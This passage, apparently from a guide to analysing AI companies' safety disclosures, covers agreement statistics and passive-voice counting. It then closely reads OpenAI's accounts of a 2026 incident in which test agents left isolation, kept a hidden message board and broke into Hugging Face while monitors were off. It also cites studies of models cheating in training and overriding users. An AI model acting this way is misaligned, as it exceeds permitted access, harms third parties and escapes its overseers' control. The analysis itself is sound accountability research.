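They agree on 40 clauses out of 50, or 80%. Some of that is luck, because both choose "named" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coder A chose "named" for 72% of the clauses and coder B for 68%. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have picked "named" for 0.72 × 0.68 = 49% of the clauses and "missing" for 0.28 × 0.32 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. The coders agreed on 80% of the clauses, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

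Zhu used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0.53 for the same table. Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667, so these two coders need better rules before anyone relies on their totals. They should review the ten clauses they coded differently, rewrite the rule that caused the disagreements, and code a fresh sample, because recoding the old clauses would mostly test whether they remember the discussion.

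The correction for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. In one of Zhu's checks, two sets of codes agreed on 93% of rows about whether a change was material, yet alpha was only 0.43. Nearly all of those rows were material. Two coders who each marked a random 93% of rows as material would agree on about 87% of all rows. Suppressed actors are likely to be rare in system cards, so a study that reported only percentage agreement on them could look far more reliable than it was.

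Zhu's second coders were all AI models from Anthropic's Claude family, and the documents included Anthropic's own. One model coded everything three times, and its runs agreed closely, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty. They matched Zhu's final codes almost perfectly on whether a change was material. Agreement was weaker on whether the company had announced the change fully, partly or not at all, with an alpha of only about 0.6. Zhu acknowledges that no other person coded the material independently, and has published the sample so that others can do so.

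Some researchers don't calculate an agreement statistic. For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026), two annotators examined twelve online tools separately, discussed their differences and published the answers they settled on. The researchers considered the task too small to need a measure of agreement. Discussion probably improved the answers, but outsiders can't tell how much the two annotators disagreed at first.

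### Counting with software

Hand coding is slow, but a program can search thousands of documents for passives. *PassivePy* (Sepehri, Mirshafiee and Markowitz, 2023) presents a program that labels each word's part of speech, works out how the words in a sentence relate, and looks for patterns such as a form of "be" followed by a past participle. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this program to 105,642 calls in which American managers answered analysts' questions about their results. The 2026 paper cites 98% agreement with human coders, with a false-positive rate of 2.7% and a false-negative rate of 2.2%.

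Because passives are rare in such calls, even these small error rates can make many of the flagged sentences wrong. The program flagged 6.5% of sentences on average. If it wrongly flags 2.7% of sentences without a passive and misses 2.2% of those with one, then about 40 in every 1,000 sentences contain a passive. The program would find 39 of them and wrongly flag another 26, so two in every five flagged sentences would be mistakes. The true share depends on whether the error rates hold for this kind of speech, but this estimate is a reason to be cautious about quoting flagged sentences as evidence.

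Averages over many calls can still be reliable despite errors like these. Among the companies that beat forecasts by the most, returns on the day of the announcement averaged 4.38% when managers used the fewest passives and 2.74% when they used the most, although the gap closed over the next quarter. The researchers found the most passives in utilities, health care and energy, where a passive is often accurate because regulators and commodity prices determine much of what happens to a company. They chose the question sessions because managers' answers are largely unscripted. By contrast, staff can draft and edit a system card for weeks.

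Going by its rules, PassivePy should flag two of the eight sentences in OpenAI's introduction: the one that says the model "is being treated" and "is being deployed", and the one with "designed". It would miss "activating the associated safeguards", and it would not identify OpenAI as the one treating the model this way. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI writes that earlier models' results "were reviewed by the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI leadership" and then "were determined not to meet" the High level. A sentence-by-sentence measure like the one used for the calls scores this as passive, even though the sentence names the reviewers. The *PassivePy Manual* describes separate settings for "full" passives, which usually means those with a "by" phrase, and "truncated" passives, those without one. Anyone studying responsibility should use these settings, because passives that named the agent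 did little to reduce blame in the police experiment.

Even a count limited to agentless passives is weak evidence of how a text assigns responsibility. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, searched the titles and abstracts of 366 papers on generative AI in higher education and found 800 passives, 780 of them (98%) without an agent. The search matched any form of "be" followed by a past participle, which can include plain descriptions such as "teachers are worried". Poudyal warns that the counts are not a precise measure of grammar and leaves coding by a second researcher to future work. Poudyal also read 166 expressions of duty, such as "must" and "accountable for", in context to see who bore the duty. Only 33 of them (20%) had no identifiable bearer. This second count is a much more direct measure of who has to answer, so the 780 agentless passives are not proof of mass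 evasion.

Hedges are harder to count than passives because they depend on meaning. Many researchers use word lists, but *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) shows that these can be badly wrong. Chen analysed 85 interviews with four public commentators. According to a word list, the investor Ray Dalio sounded more certain in the months when he was gloomier, with a correlation of 0.85. When an AI model classified whole sentences instead, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. Of the 547 Dalio sentences that the list marked as certain, the model classified 223 differently. One was marked for the words "never" and "absolutely", but the full phrase was "never absolutely totally confident". The list also counted "a certain body" as certainty and missed the "sort of" in "sort of clear". Chen compared the list with AI models rather than human coders, but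 the errors in these examples are clear from the wording.

Coding OpenAI's introduction with a word list would produce the same kinds of errors. "We do not have definitive evidence" would count as confident if the list included "definitive" as a word for certainty, and "as easily available as possible" would count as doubtful if it included "possible" as a hedge.

Genre also affects how often a text hedges. In the study of compliance checkers, the researchers searched 48 reports produced by the tools for 213 hedging cues and found at least one cue in 65% of sentences on average, compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific writing. They caution that the comparison isn't fair, because advice about a law often has to depend on facts the tool doesn't have. A system card mixes test results, legal caution and advertising, so a single hedge rate for the whole card would mostly reflect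 how much of each it contains.

Large language models can use context when coding text, but a model that scores well in testing may still make many errors on new text. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had a model apply six codes to 3,000 emails from software projects. In testing, the model had scored between 0.74 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. When the researchers audited 360 passages to which the model had assigned a code, they found that between 8% and 54% of its decisions were wrong, depending on the code. They had a second model reread each passage and look for faults in the first model's reasoning. For system cards, a person should also check a random sample of the clauses that the model did not flag, because an audit of flagged passages can't reveal missing actors that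 the model overlooked.

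## Finding the missing decisions in an incident disclosure

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) described the incident in a post on 21 July and added updates on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August, it published a second post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a long technical report. The August documents fill some of the gaps in the July post, so readers can check which ones mattered.

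### The incident in brief

In May, AI agents running on models in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI calls this a "message board". By late May some agents had also reached the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. On 4 July their activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Staff repaired it, and OpenAI's hacking tests started again on 7 July. The next day agents set up a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, mostly while working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in.

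Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's systems led its staff to the agents. The staff contacted Hugging Face the next day about credentials they had found, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

### The July passage

The July post describes the incident under the heading "What happened during this incident". The table sorts the clauses in that section by grammatical subject. It follows the coding sheet's rules for clauses but leaves out participle phrases such as "knowing this", which have no subject of their own.

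| Subject | Clauses | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| The models | 10 | identified and chained; were hyperfocused; spent; identified and exploited; performed; reached; inferred; searched for and found; could use; chained together |
| OpenAI, as "we" | 4 | estimate; have disclosed; are working; are grateful |
| A team at OpenAI | 2 | discovered; connected |
| A third party (Hugging Face) | 3 | hosted; detected and stopped; had begun |
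| Nobody (a thing or event) | 5 | occurred; prompts; run; suggests; acts |
| Total | 24 | |

The models are the subject of more clauses than OpenAI, its teams and Hugging Face combined. "We" is the subject of four clauses, three of which concern the aftermath. In those, OpenAI has disclosed a flaw to a vendor, is working with Hugging Face and is grateful to it. The fourth, "We estimate", is the only one about something the company did before the attack. The disclosure describes the rest of the test setup in clauses such as "Our benchmarks run in a highly isolated environment", which leaves out who designed or checked the isolation.

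Most of this has an innocent explanation. The passage is about an attack that the models carried out. OpenAI had known of its involvement for about a day and called its findings preliminary. A count of ten out of 24 is not by itself evidence of evasion.

The most misleading sentence in the passage, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally," is active and names the team. It comes straight after a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so "this anomalous activity" seems to include that attack. According to the August documents, the team noticed suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, and needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two. The July post opens by crediting Hugging Face with detecting the break-in, which makes the later sentence less misleading. Still, a coder should check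 not only whether a clause names an actor, but also what that actor is supposed to have done and when.

OpenAI later added updates to the post, so the wording might also have changed. The day after publication, the programmer Simon Willison quoted about two thirds of the passage in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), and the sentences he quoted match the later copy. He didn't quote the sentence about the security team.

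### The August passage

The second passage, "Message board is wiped and rebuilt", covers the outage in early July and the warnings before it. The passage has only ten clauses, so the table can show who acted in each.

| Clause | Subject | Who acted, or failed to | How a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sustained agent activity had destabilized the affected Artifactory instance" | nobody | the agents | "agent" is part of the noun phrase |
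| "a security incident was opened" | nobody | responders | the technical report names them |
| "The security team blocked…, removed…, and later rebuilt Artifactory" | a team | the security team | named |
| "This had the side effect of clearing the message board" | nobody | the security team | the sentence before |
| "cybersecurity evaluations resumed" | nobody | OpenAI | "we restarted", in the next part of the post |
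| implications "were not yet understood" | nobody | unknown | |
| "an internal team observed an agent" using the board | a team | a team at OpenAI | named only as "internal" |
| the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" | nobody | the leaders, or whoever didn't tell them | the leaders appear by role |
| "We are continuing to review the process and operating practices" | "we" | OpenAI | named |
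| "that shaped detection and response activities" | nobody | whoever set the practices | |

Seven clauses have nobody as their subject, two have a team and one has "we". None has the models or third parties as its subject. Comparing this passage with July's would be unfair, since one describes the agents' attack and the other describes how staff responded to an outage. A better comparison is the next part of the August post, which covers the attack. There, agents "found", "discovered" and "exploited" things in sentence after sentence. The post tends to leave out human subjects when it describes what OpenAI's staff did before the attack, but not consistently, since the part about the attack also contains "we restarted" and "we did not enable".

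OpenAI's security team wiped the message board and the agents rebuilt it, but the heading's phrase "is wiped and rebuilt" doesn't show that the actor changed.

The phrase "side effect" implies that the message board was cleared by accident, in which case OpenAI's staff may not have known on 5 July that it existed. Deliberate clearing would mean that somebody did know. OpenAI's staff had described the same events at Black Hat, a security conference, three weeks before the disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported from the talk that OpenAI "cleared the message board", and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, wrote that the company "deletes the messages". Both are paraphrases, and a journalist shortening a talk could easily have made a side effect sound deliberate. The video of the talk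 is public, so readers can check the speakers' exact words.

### One choice in six wordings

OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards that it uses in its products. Its three documents report this in several ways.

| Where | Wording | Form |
|---|---|---|
| July post, list of actions | safeguards "were intentionally not enabled" | agentless passive |
| July post, the passage above | "We estimate maximal cyber capabilities by running this evaluation without production classifiers" | active |
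| August post | "we did not enable the same level of safeguards" | active |
| August post, later | "These protections were not applied" | agentless passive |
| August post, later still | "These monitors did not run" | inanimate subject |
| Technical report | "with certain safeguards disabled" | participle |

Both posts mix active and passive sentences, though the first and third rows alone could suggest that OpenAI obscured its role in July and admitted it in August. The July post already had an active sentence about the missing classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests. The August post said "we did not enable" but returned to the passive in a later section on safeguards. OpenAI is therefore backgrounded, not suppressed, in both posts.

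The passive sentence from July reveals more in one respect, because "intentionally" shows that somebody made a choice. August's "We did not enable" could describe an oversight, although the surrounding sentences explain that the company wanted to find out what its models could do.

On the day of the July post, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) kept the passive, reporting OpenAI as saying that safeguards "were intentionally reduced". Willison, working from the same post, wrote that "OpenAI removed safety filters". News reports can repeat a company's passive wording, as they seem to do with police departments' wording, but a writer who thinks about who did what can name the actor.

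OpenAI says it switched off safeguards because they would hide a model's full ability. That makes sense for a classifier that stops a model from hacking, but it doesn't explain the absence of monitors that read a model's written reasoning and alert staff, since a monitor that only watches wouldn't lower the model's score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

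OpenAI's technical report comes closest to an explanation when it notes that such monitoring had "particularly focused" on staff using models for coding rather than on research workloads. Perhaps somebody considered monitoring these tests and decided against it, or perhaps nobody thought of it. "These monitors did not run" fits both cases, though an overseer would want to treat them differently.

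"We estimate" is similarly unclear. The present tense describes a standing practice, so it does not show whether anyone reconsidered that practice for this research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to notice the problem before the agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, "an internal team" saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The clause is in the active voice, but "an internal team" could be almost anyone in the company's research or security departments.

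The next warning, on 27 June, appears only in the technical report. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route into the network. The on-call response staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". This is the clearest human decision in any of the three documents. As van Leeuwen warned, readers can discover its omission from the August post only by comparing the post with the report.

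The report's closing table of "Key Technical Events" also leaves out the late-May sighting and the June advice, two occasions when staff didn't step in. The table does record that responders opened an incident on 5 July and began stopping test runs on 19 July, so the omissions are hard to defend on the grounds that it covers only technical events.

In the account of 5 July, "a security incident was opened" omits who opened it, but this hardly matters because most readers would guess correctly that responders did. The claim that the implications "were not yet understood" is harder to interpret because it omits who didn't understand them. Some responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. They may not have understood why it was dangerous, or the claim may be true only of other people. "Yet" also makes the delay sound natural, as if understanding were bound to come eventually.

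"Not apparent to the leaders responsible" identifies whose knowledge was lacking, but "apparent" describes the facts, not what anyone did with them. The same words would fit three failures that call for different remedies: the responders may never have told the leaders about the board, the leaders may have been told but missed its importance, or the leaders may have approved a repair without asking what had caused the outage.

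OpenAI does admit fault. Its August post acknowledges "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" and adds that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, has nearly the same sentence but with "could have". Saying "should" admits that the company fell short of a standard, while saying "could" admits only that things might have gone differently. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quoted the "could" version, so its readers saw the weaker admission. Both versions say the signals would trigger the response, without mentioning anyone who had to read them.

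Someone who has read all three documents still can't tell:

- which team saw the message board in late May, and whether it told anyone
- whom the on-call staff advised on 27 June, and who decided to let the run continue
- whether the people handling the July outage had seen the June finding
- which leaders were unaware of the board, and when each of them learned of it
- who approved the restart on 7 July, and what that person knew
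- who chose to run the test without monitors, or whether anyone made that choice

The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research doesn't settle these points, because OpenAI asked the two non-profits to cover only 7 to 13 July.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced a summary of a later *New York Times* story, from 29 September. According to the summary, two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. If accurate, this account would make OpenAI's phrase "not apparent to the leaders" a much narrower statement than it first seems. It wouldn't contradict the phrase, because executives could have known that monitoring was weak while the leaders handling the July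 outage knew nothing about a message board.

### Who acted, the model or the company?

OpenAI's July account drew criticism within days for presenting the models as the actors. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that this framing needlessly humanises the software and draws criticism away from the company. He called switching off safeguards "a human decision". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, was struck that, as far as he could tell, the system "did this hack all by itself", with the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations.

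Cools is mostly talking about what people chose before the test, and Shea-Blymyer about what the models did once it was running. Evidence OpenAI gathered after the incident supports both. The company measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. So people's choices had a very large effect on what the model did. The choice of model mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model of comparable scale, took part in the same incident with reduced safeguards, but the research model drove the main break-in. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the incident wasn't a controlled experiment.

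Cools and Shea-Blymyer do conflict on one point, Cools's claim that the AI "followed specific instructions based on the prompt". In the test, the agents did have instructions to hack something, but the reasoning OpenAI published suggests they knew Hugging Face wasn't the target. One agent noted that its instructions were to "exploit target, not external HF". Others saw what was happening on the message board and refused to join in, one of them because it was "clearly unethical". These refusals would be hard to explain if the instructions alone had caused the attack. OpenAI hasn't published the prompt, as Forlini points out, so outsiders can't check its exact instructions.

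Shea-Blymyer does include people in his account. He compared the test to telling a student to do bad things, locking the room and leaving for the weekend. In that comparison, somebody sets the task and then leaves the student unsupervised.

"All by itself" also leaves out the history behind the models' independence. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, agents found ways to cheat, and the August post says this behaviour "was subsequently reinforced", which is another agentless passive. The company's own training process rewarded the cheating, though OpenAI didn't intend it to. "The model acted on its own" and "the company made it likely to act this way" can therefore describe the same event.

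In September, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", especially its failure to take more drastic action once researchers knew what the agents were doing. His letter also referred to "AI models going rogue", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). So at least one reader could treat the models as actors and still blame the company. But Hawley was responding to the August findings, which included some of what the staff had known, and the July post would have given him much less basis for that criticism.

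In a newspaper column, *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing about the agents as "civilizations" whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding words for intention when the behaviour is hard to understand without them. He has a point, because a sentence such as "the agents were looking for answers on Hugging Face" explains what they did better than a list of network requests would, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that the agents have feelings. Olson's stronger objection is that talk of rogue agents makes it easy to forget that OpenAI had seen warning signs and failed to act on them. A writer can fix that by adding the missing sentences about the staff, without deleting the ones about the agents.

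### Reasons for leaving people out

A company may have good reasons not to say who made a mistake. Many software companies hold "blameless" reviews after a failure, because engineers who expect punishment will keep quiet and the company will then learn less about its failures. Those involved describe what they saw and did. The reviewers assume these people acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for the conditions that made the mistake easy to make. A blameless reviewer wouldn't need the engineer's name to ask why the advice on 27 June seemed reasonable to the on-call staff, or whether they had any rule for what to do about agents that send each other messages.

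Parts of OpenAI's report read as blameless, though OpenAI doesn't describe it that way. OpenAI explains that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and promises clearer triggers for raising an alarm and clearer "decision rights" over stopping and restarting tests.

Staff silence is a real worry at OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had dismissed three safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. The three wrote in an open letter that current employees were "afraid to speak". OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and didn't link the dismissals to the incident. Whoever is right, leaving names out of a public report does little to encourage candour if staff fear for their jobs anyway.

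Legal exposure gives the company a more self-interested reason for leaving decisions out. Fortune (2026) pointed out that hacking another company is a felony when a human does it, and that the law is unclear on whether an AI agent counts as an extension of its maker. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A sentence identifying who approved the restart, and what that person knew, could help a prosecutor or anyone suing the company. OpenAI's technical report says that outside lawyers took part in the response and that the security firm CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist the lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way partly to keep the findings confidential in court, although OpenAI doesn't give that as its reason. The legal risk may explain a gap in the account, but it also gives an overseer reason to want the gap filled.

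Security is a good reason to withhold technical details that would help someone repeat the attack. It may also justify withholding employees' names, since attackers could target them. But it is a poor reason to hide which part of the company approved a restart, because that information would be of little use to an attacker.

None of these reasons rules out naming roles. American air accident investigators write about "the captain" and "the first officer", so readers learn what each did without learning who they were. US law keeps those investigators' reports out of civil damages suits, though, and a company's own report doesn't have that protection. OpenAI's technical report already names some roles, including "responders" and "on-call response staff", so the company evidently thinks it can safely name at least those.

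The disclosure is uneven in how it attributes decisions to people. It uses an active verb for the on-call staff, who are unlikely to be senior, saying they "advised" against stopping the run, a decision that turned out badly. The leaders appear only as people to whom something was "not apparent". The disclosure doesn't say who decided on the restart, which probably needed someone with more authority. This may reflect what the investigators managed to establish, but it attributes the most visible human error to the people with the least power, which a blameless review is supposed to prevent.

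OpenAI could have written, if it were true, that "the manager responsible for cybersecurity tests approved the restart on 7 July without having seen the responders' finding of 27 June". This would not name anyone or reveal how the agents got out. Colleagues would still know who the manager was, and outsiders might too if only one person held the job. If that is a problem, the company could give the manager's seniority instead of their role, which would still show how far up the warnings had reached.

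## Deciding where a document places the risk

OpenAI's July post about the Hugging Face break-in described a danger that came from the models, and its August documents added the warnings that staff had missed. Both accounts can be accurate, but someone who reads only the July post will probably want better-behaved models, while someone who reads the August documents will want clearer rules about who can stop a test. The last column of the coding sheet records this difference by showing where each clause places the risk.

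### Four places for a risk

| Where the risk lies | Wording that marks it | Example | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model or one of its abilities is the subject, often with "capable of", "tends to" or "safer" | "The model can design a dangerous virus." | More training, or no release until the model passes its tests |
| Harmful users | "Misuse", "malicious", "threat actors" | "Terrorists could misuse the model to design a virus." | Bans, filters and identity checks |
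| The surroundings | Tools, network access, customers' products, competitors, "deployment context" | "The model has access to laboratory equipment." | Engineering, such as isolation, permissions and monitoring |
| The developer's decisions | The company or a manager is the subject of a verb such as "released" or "switched off", and the danger follows from that act | "We released the model before the filter was ready." | A different decision, or a rule about who gets to make it |

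A company can name itself in a sentence and still place the risk elsewhere. On the page introducing its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, OpenAI wrote "We have decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI is making the decision, but the sentence places the risk in what the system can do. On the same page, OpenAI mentions "new risks like broader user reach and terminal access", which places risk in the system's surroundings, since a terminal is a tool that lets the AI agent run code. When it is unclear where a sentence places the risk, it helps to ask what would have to change to prevent the harm.

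Some cases belong in two rows. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Marcus, a fictional founder closing his startup, asks GPT-5.5 to remove a $35,000 transfer to himself from a file of company assets, and the model does it. The researchers call Marcus "plainly the harmful actor" but also fault the model, which had already read enough in his files to recognise the problem. In another run, the model worked against Marcus and warned his investors after he had told it to stop. Banning fraudsters might have prevented the first outcome, but it would do little about a model that overrides its user whenever it thinks it has good reason.

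### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, writers on AI risk commonly divided it into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain", meaning the system's behaviour or the person who misused it. Policymakers who think this way will try to reform or punish that person, or make the engineers more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted policymakers to consider structure as well, by which they meant the incentives and competition that shape how people build and use a technology. They argued that in many situations changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, just as after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the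 slide.

Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

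"Structure" here covers both the market around Uber and the choices people made inside the company. It is better to separate the two when reading company documents, because a company can describe competitive pressure at length without mentioning what it decided to do under that pressure. The researcher Rohin Shah raised a related problem in a comment on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. So a company that writes about structural risk may be accepting less responsibility than one that admits to an accident.

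Widely used categories of AI risk still have no obvious place for a developer's decisions. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, summarises an international expert report that sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks such as job losses and market concentration. A decision to release a model too early could contribute to any of these, but it isn't a category itself.

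### Whether safety belongs to the model

Companies often write about safety as something a model has. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, for example, calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. Engineers in older industries instead assess safety for a particular use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads, with particular speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. It contrasts this with "upstream" work on large language models, which typically deals with dangers that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

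Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that work on the model itself cannot settle most questions about misuse. For example, a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link can look like any ordinary email. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. They conclude that defences should sit mostly where attackers use the model's output, as email scanners do. They also think that a company can detect misuse more easily by reviewing an account's whole history than by having the model assess each request.

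Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the belief in safe models persists because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. Companies could establish whether a model was safe enough to release, and would owe compensation only if the model's safety guarantee failed. Without such a guarantee, it is hard to work out who should pay for what. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones, but that the law has no way to make them do so.

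A developer has a reason not to test whether its model can be used to build a complete attack. If the attack works, the developer may have no fix, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers. If a test only shows that the model gives out dangerous information, the developer can train it to stop and avoid bad press. An overseer should therefore note whether a company tested only the model's answers or tried a whole attack.

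Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that training models to refuse was useless, they and O'Keefe mostly disagree about how many exceptions there are.

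Later evidence on biology favours O'Keefe. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard steps were practical ones, such as growing cells in a laboratory. By April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* described the model's ability to troubleshoot laboratory work as "substantially above human expert baselines". Doing well on a test is far from producing a weapon, but a model that can help with the practical steps is a concern in almost any setting that gives the wrong person access to it.

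Their argument is also weaker for harm that a model does without being asked, which they mostly leave aside. The setup around the model still matters in those cases, as OpenAI found when it ran its hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

### How companies divide the risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is based on capability thresholds, which describe what an AI system might help someone do or might do on its own. In both cases, OpenAI measures the model's ability. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

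OpenAI then separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, and covers them in different parts of an appendix. For a High rating in biology, the main table requires safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, it lists only security controls. Another part of the framework narrows these gaps by calling for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is rated High in any category.

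The framework also names the people who decide. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI does not treat a bad decision by its leaders as a risk in the same way as a malicious user, because it closely tracks only dangers that come from model capabilities it can test. The board's oversight is the closest thing to a safeguard against such decisions.

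Anthropic (2025) limited its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* to threats caused largely by a model's own actions, excluding those in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". The report examined nine ways Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe, including hiding flaws in code to help later models and distorting decisions inside a major government. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

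This is a reasonable way to limit an argument, since evidence about a model's goals reveals nothing about a terrorist's. But repeating the conclusion without its scope is misleading, because the "very low" risk does not include a terrorist asking Claude for help or an employee ordering it to sabotage something. Anthropic has since brought some human intent back into scope. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, which presumably means misalignment that somebody put there on purpose.

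The pilot report also contains a rare example of a company placing risk in its own decisions. Anthropic relied partly on Claude's written reasoning as evidence that the model wasn't hiding anything. It then disclosed that "Our training process did apply some optimization pressure", which had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. The company's training choices may therefore have weakened its own evidence. Anthropic added that it had moved away from this practice in newer models.

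Meta's report on Muse Spark rates the model's chemical and biological weapons risk twice. Meta judged that releasing the model without safeguards would be "high risk", because Meta could not rule out that it would contribute substantially to an attack. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Samadi praises this separation of what a model can do from what a product is likely to cause, and notes that it makes evidence about the safeguards much more important. Meta published how often its assistant refuses dangerous requests, but withheld the full list of safeguards to avoid weakening them.

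The lower rating applies only to Meta AI, the company's own assistant. Because Meta was not offering other developers an API, which would let their software use the model, it postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help well-resourced groups develop new kinds of biological weapon. It also left out attackers who retrain the model to remove its refusals, because it assumed users could not get the model's underlying files.

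Meta tested both the bare model and the assistant built on it, and the results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that context matters. Meta AI in its default mode wrongly refused 30% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 11% for the bare model. On one internal test, Meta AI's slower "Thinking" mode flattered or gave in to users in 50% of cases, compared with 63% for the bare model.

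This distinction also weakens Meta's claim that Muse Spark leads "all peer models" in refusing requests about biological and chemical weapons. On one biological test it refused 98% of requests, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% for GPT-5.4. But Meta tested refusals on its own finished system, while it tested its rivals' models through APIs, without any extra safeguards those companies add in their apps. Some of Muse Spark's lead may therefore come from comparing a finished product with models.

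Meta identifies its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the key decision-makers on the risk ratings, which is more than many companies disclose. Yet it summarises the release decision as "We therefore release Muse Spark", and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) uses almost the same words. "Therefore" makes the release sound like a consequence of the rating, but somebody at Meta had to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable. An overseer would want to know who decided and what they considered.

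### Recent system cards

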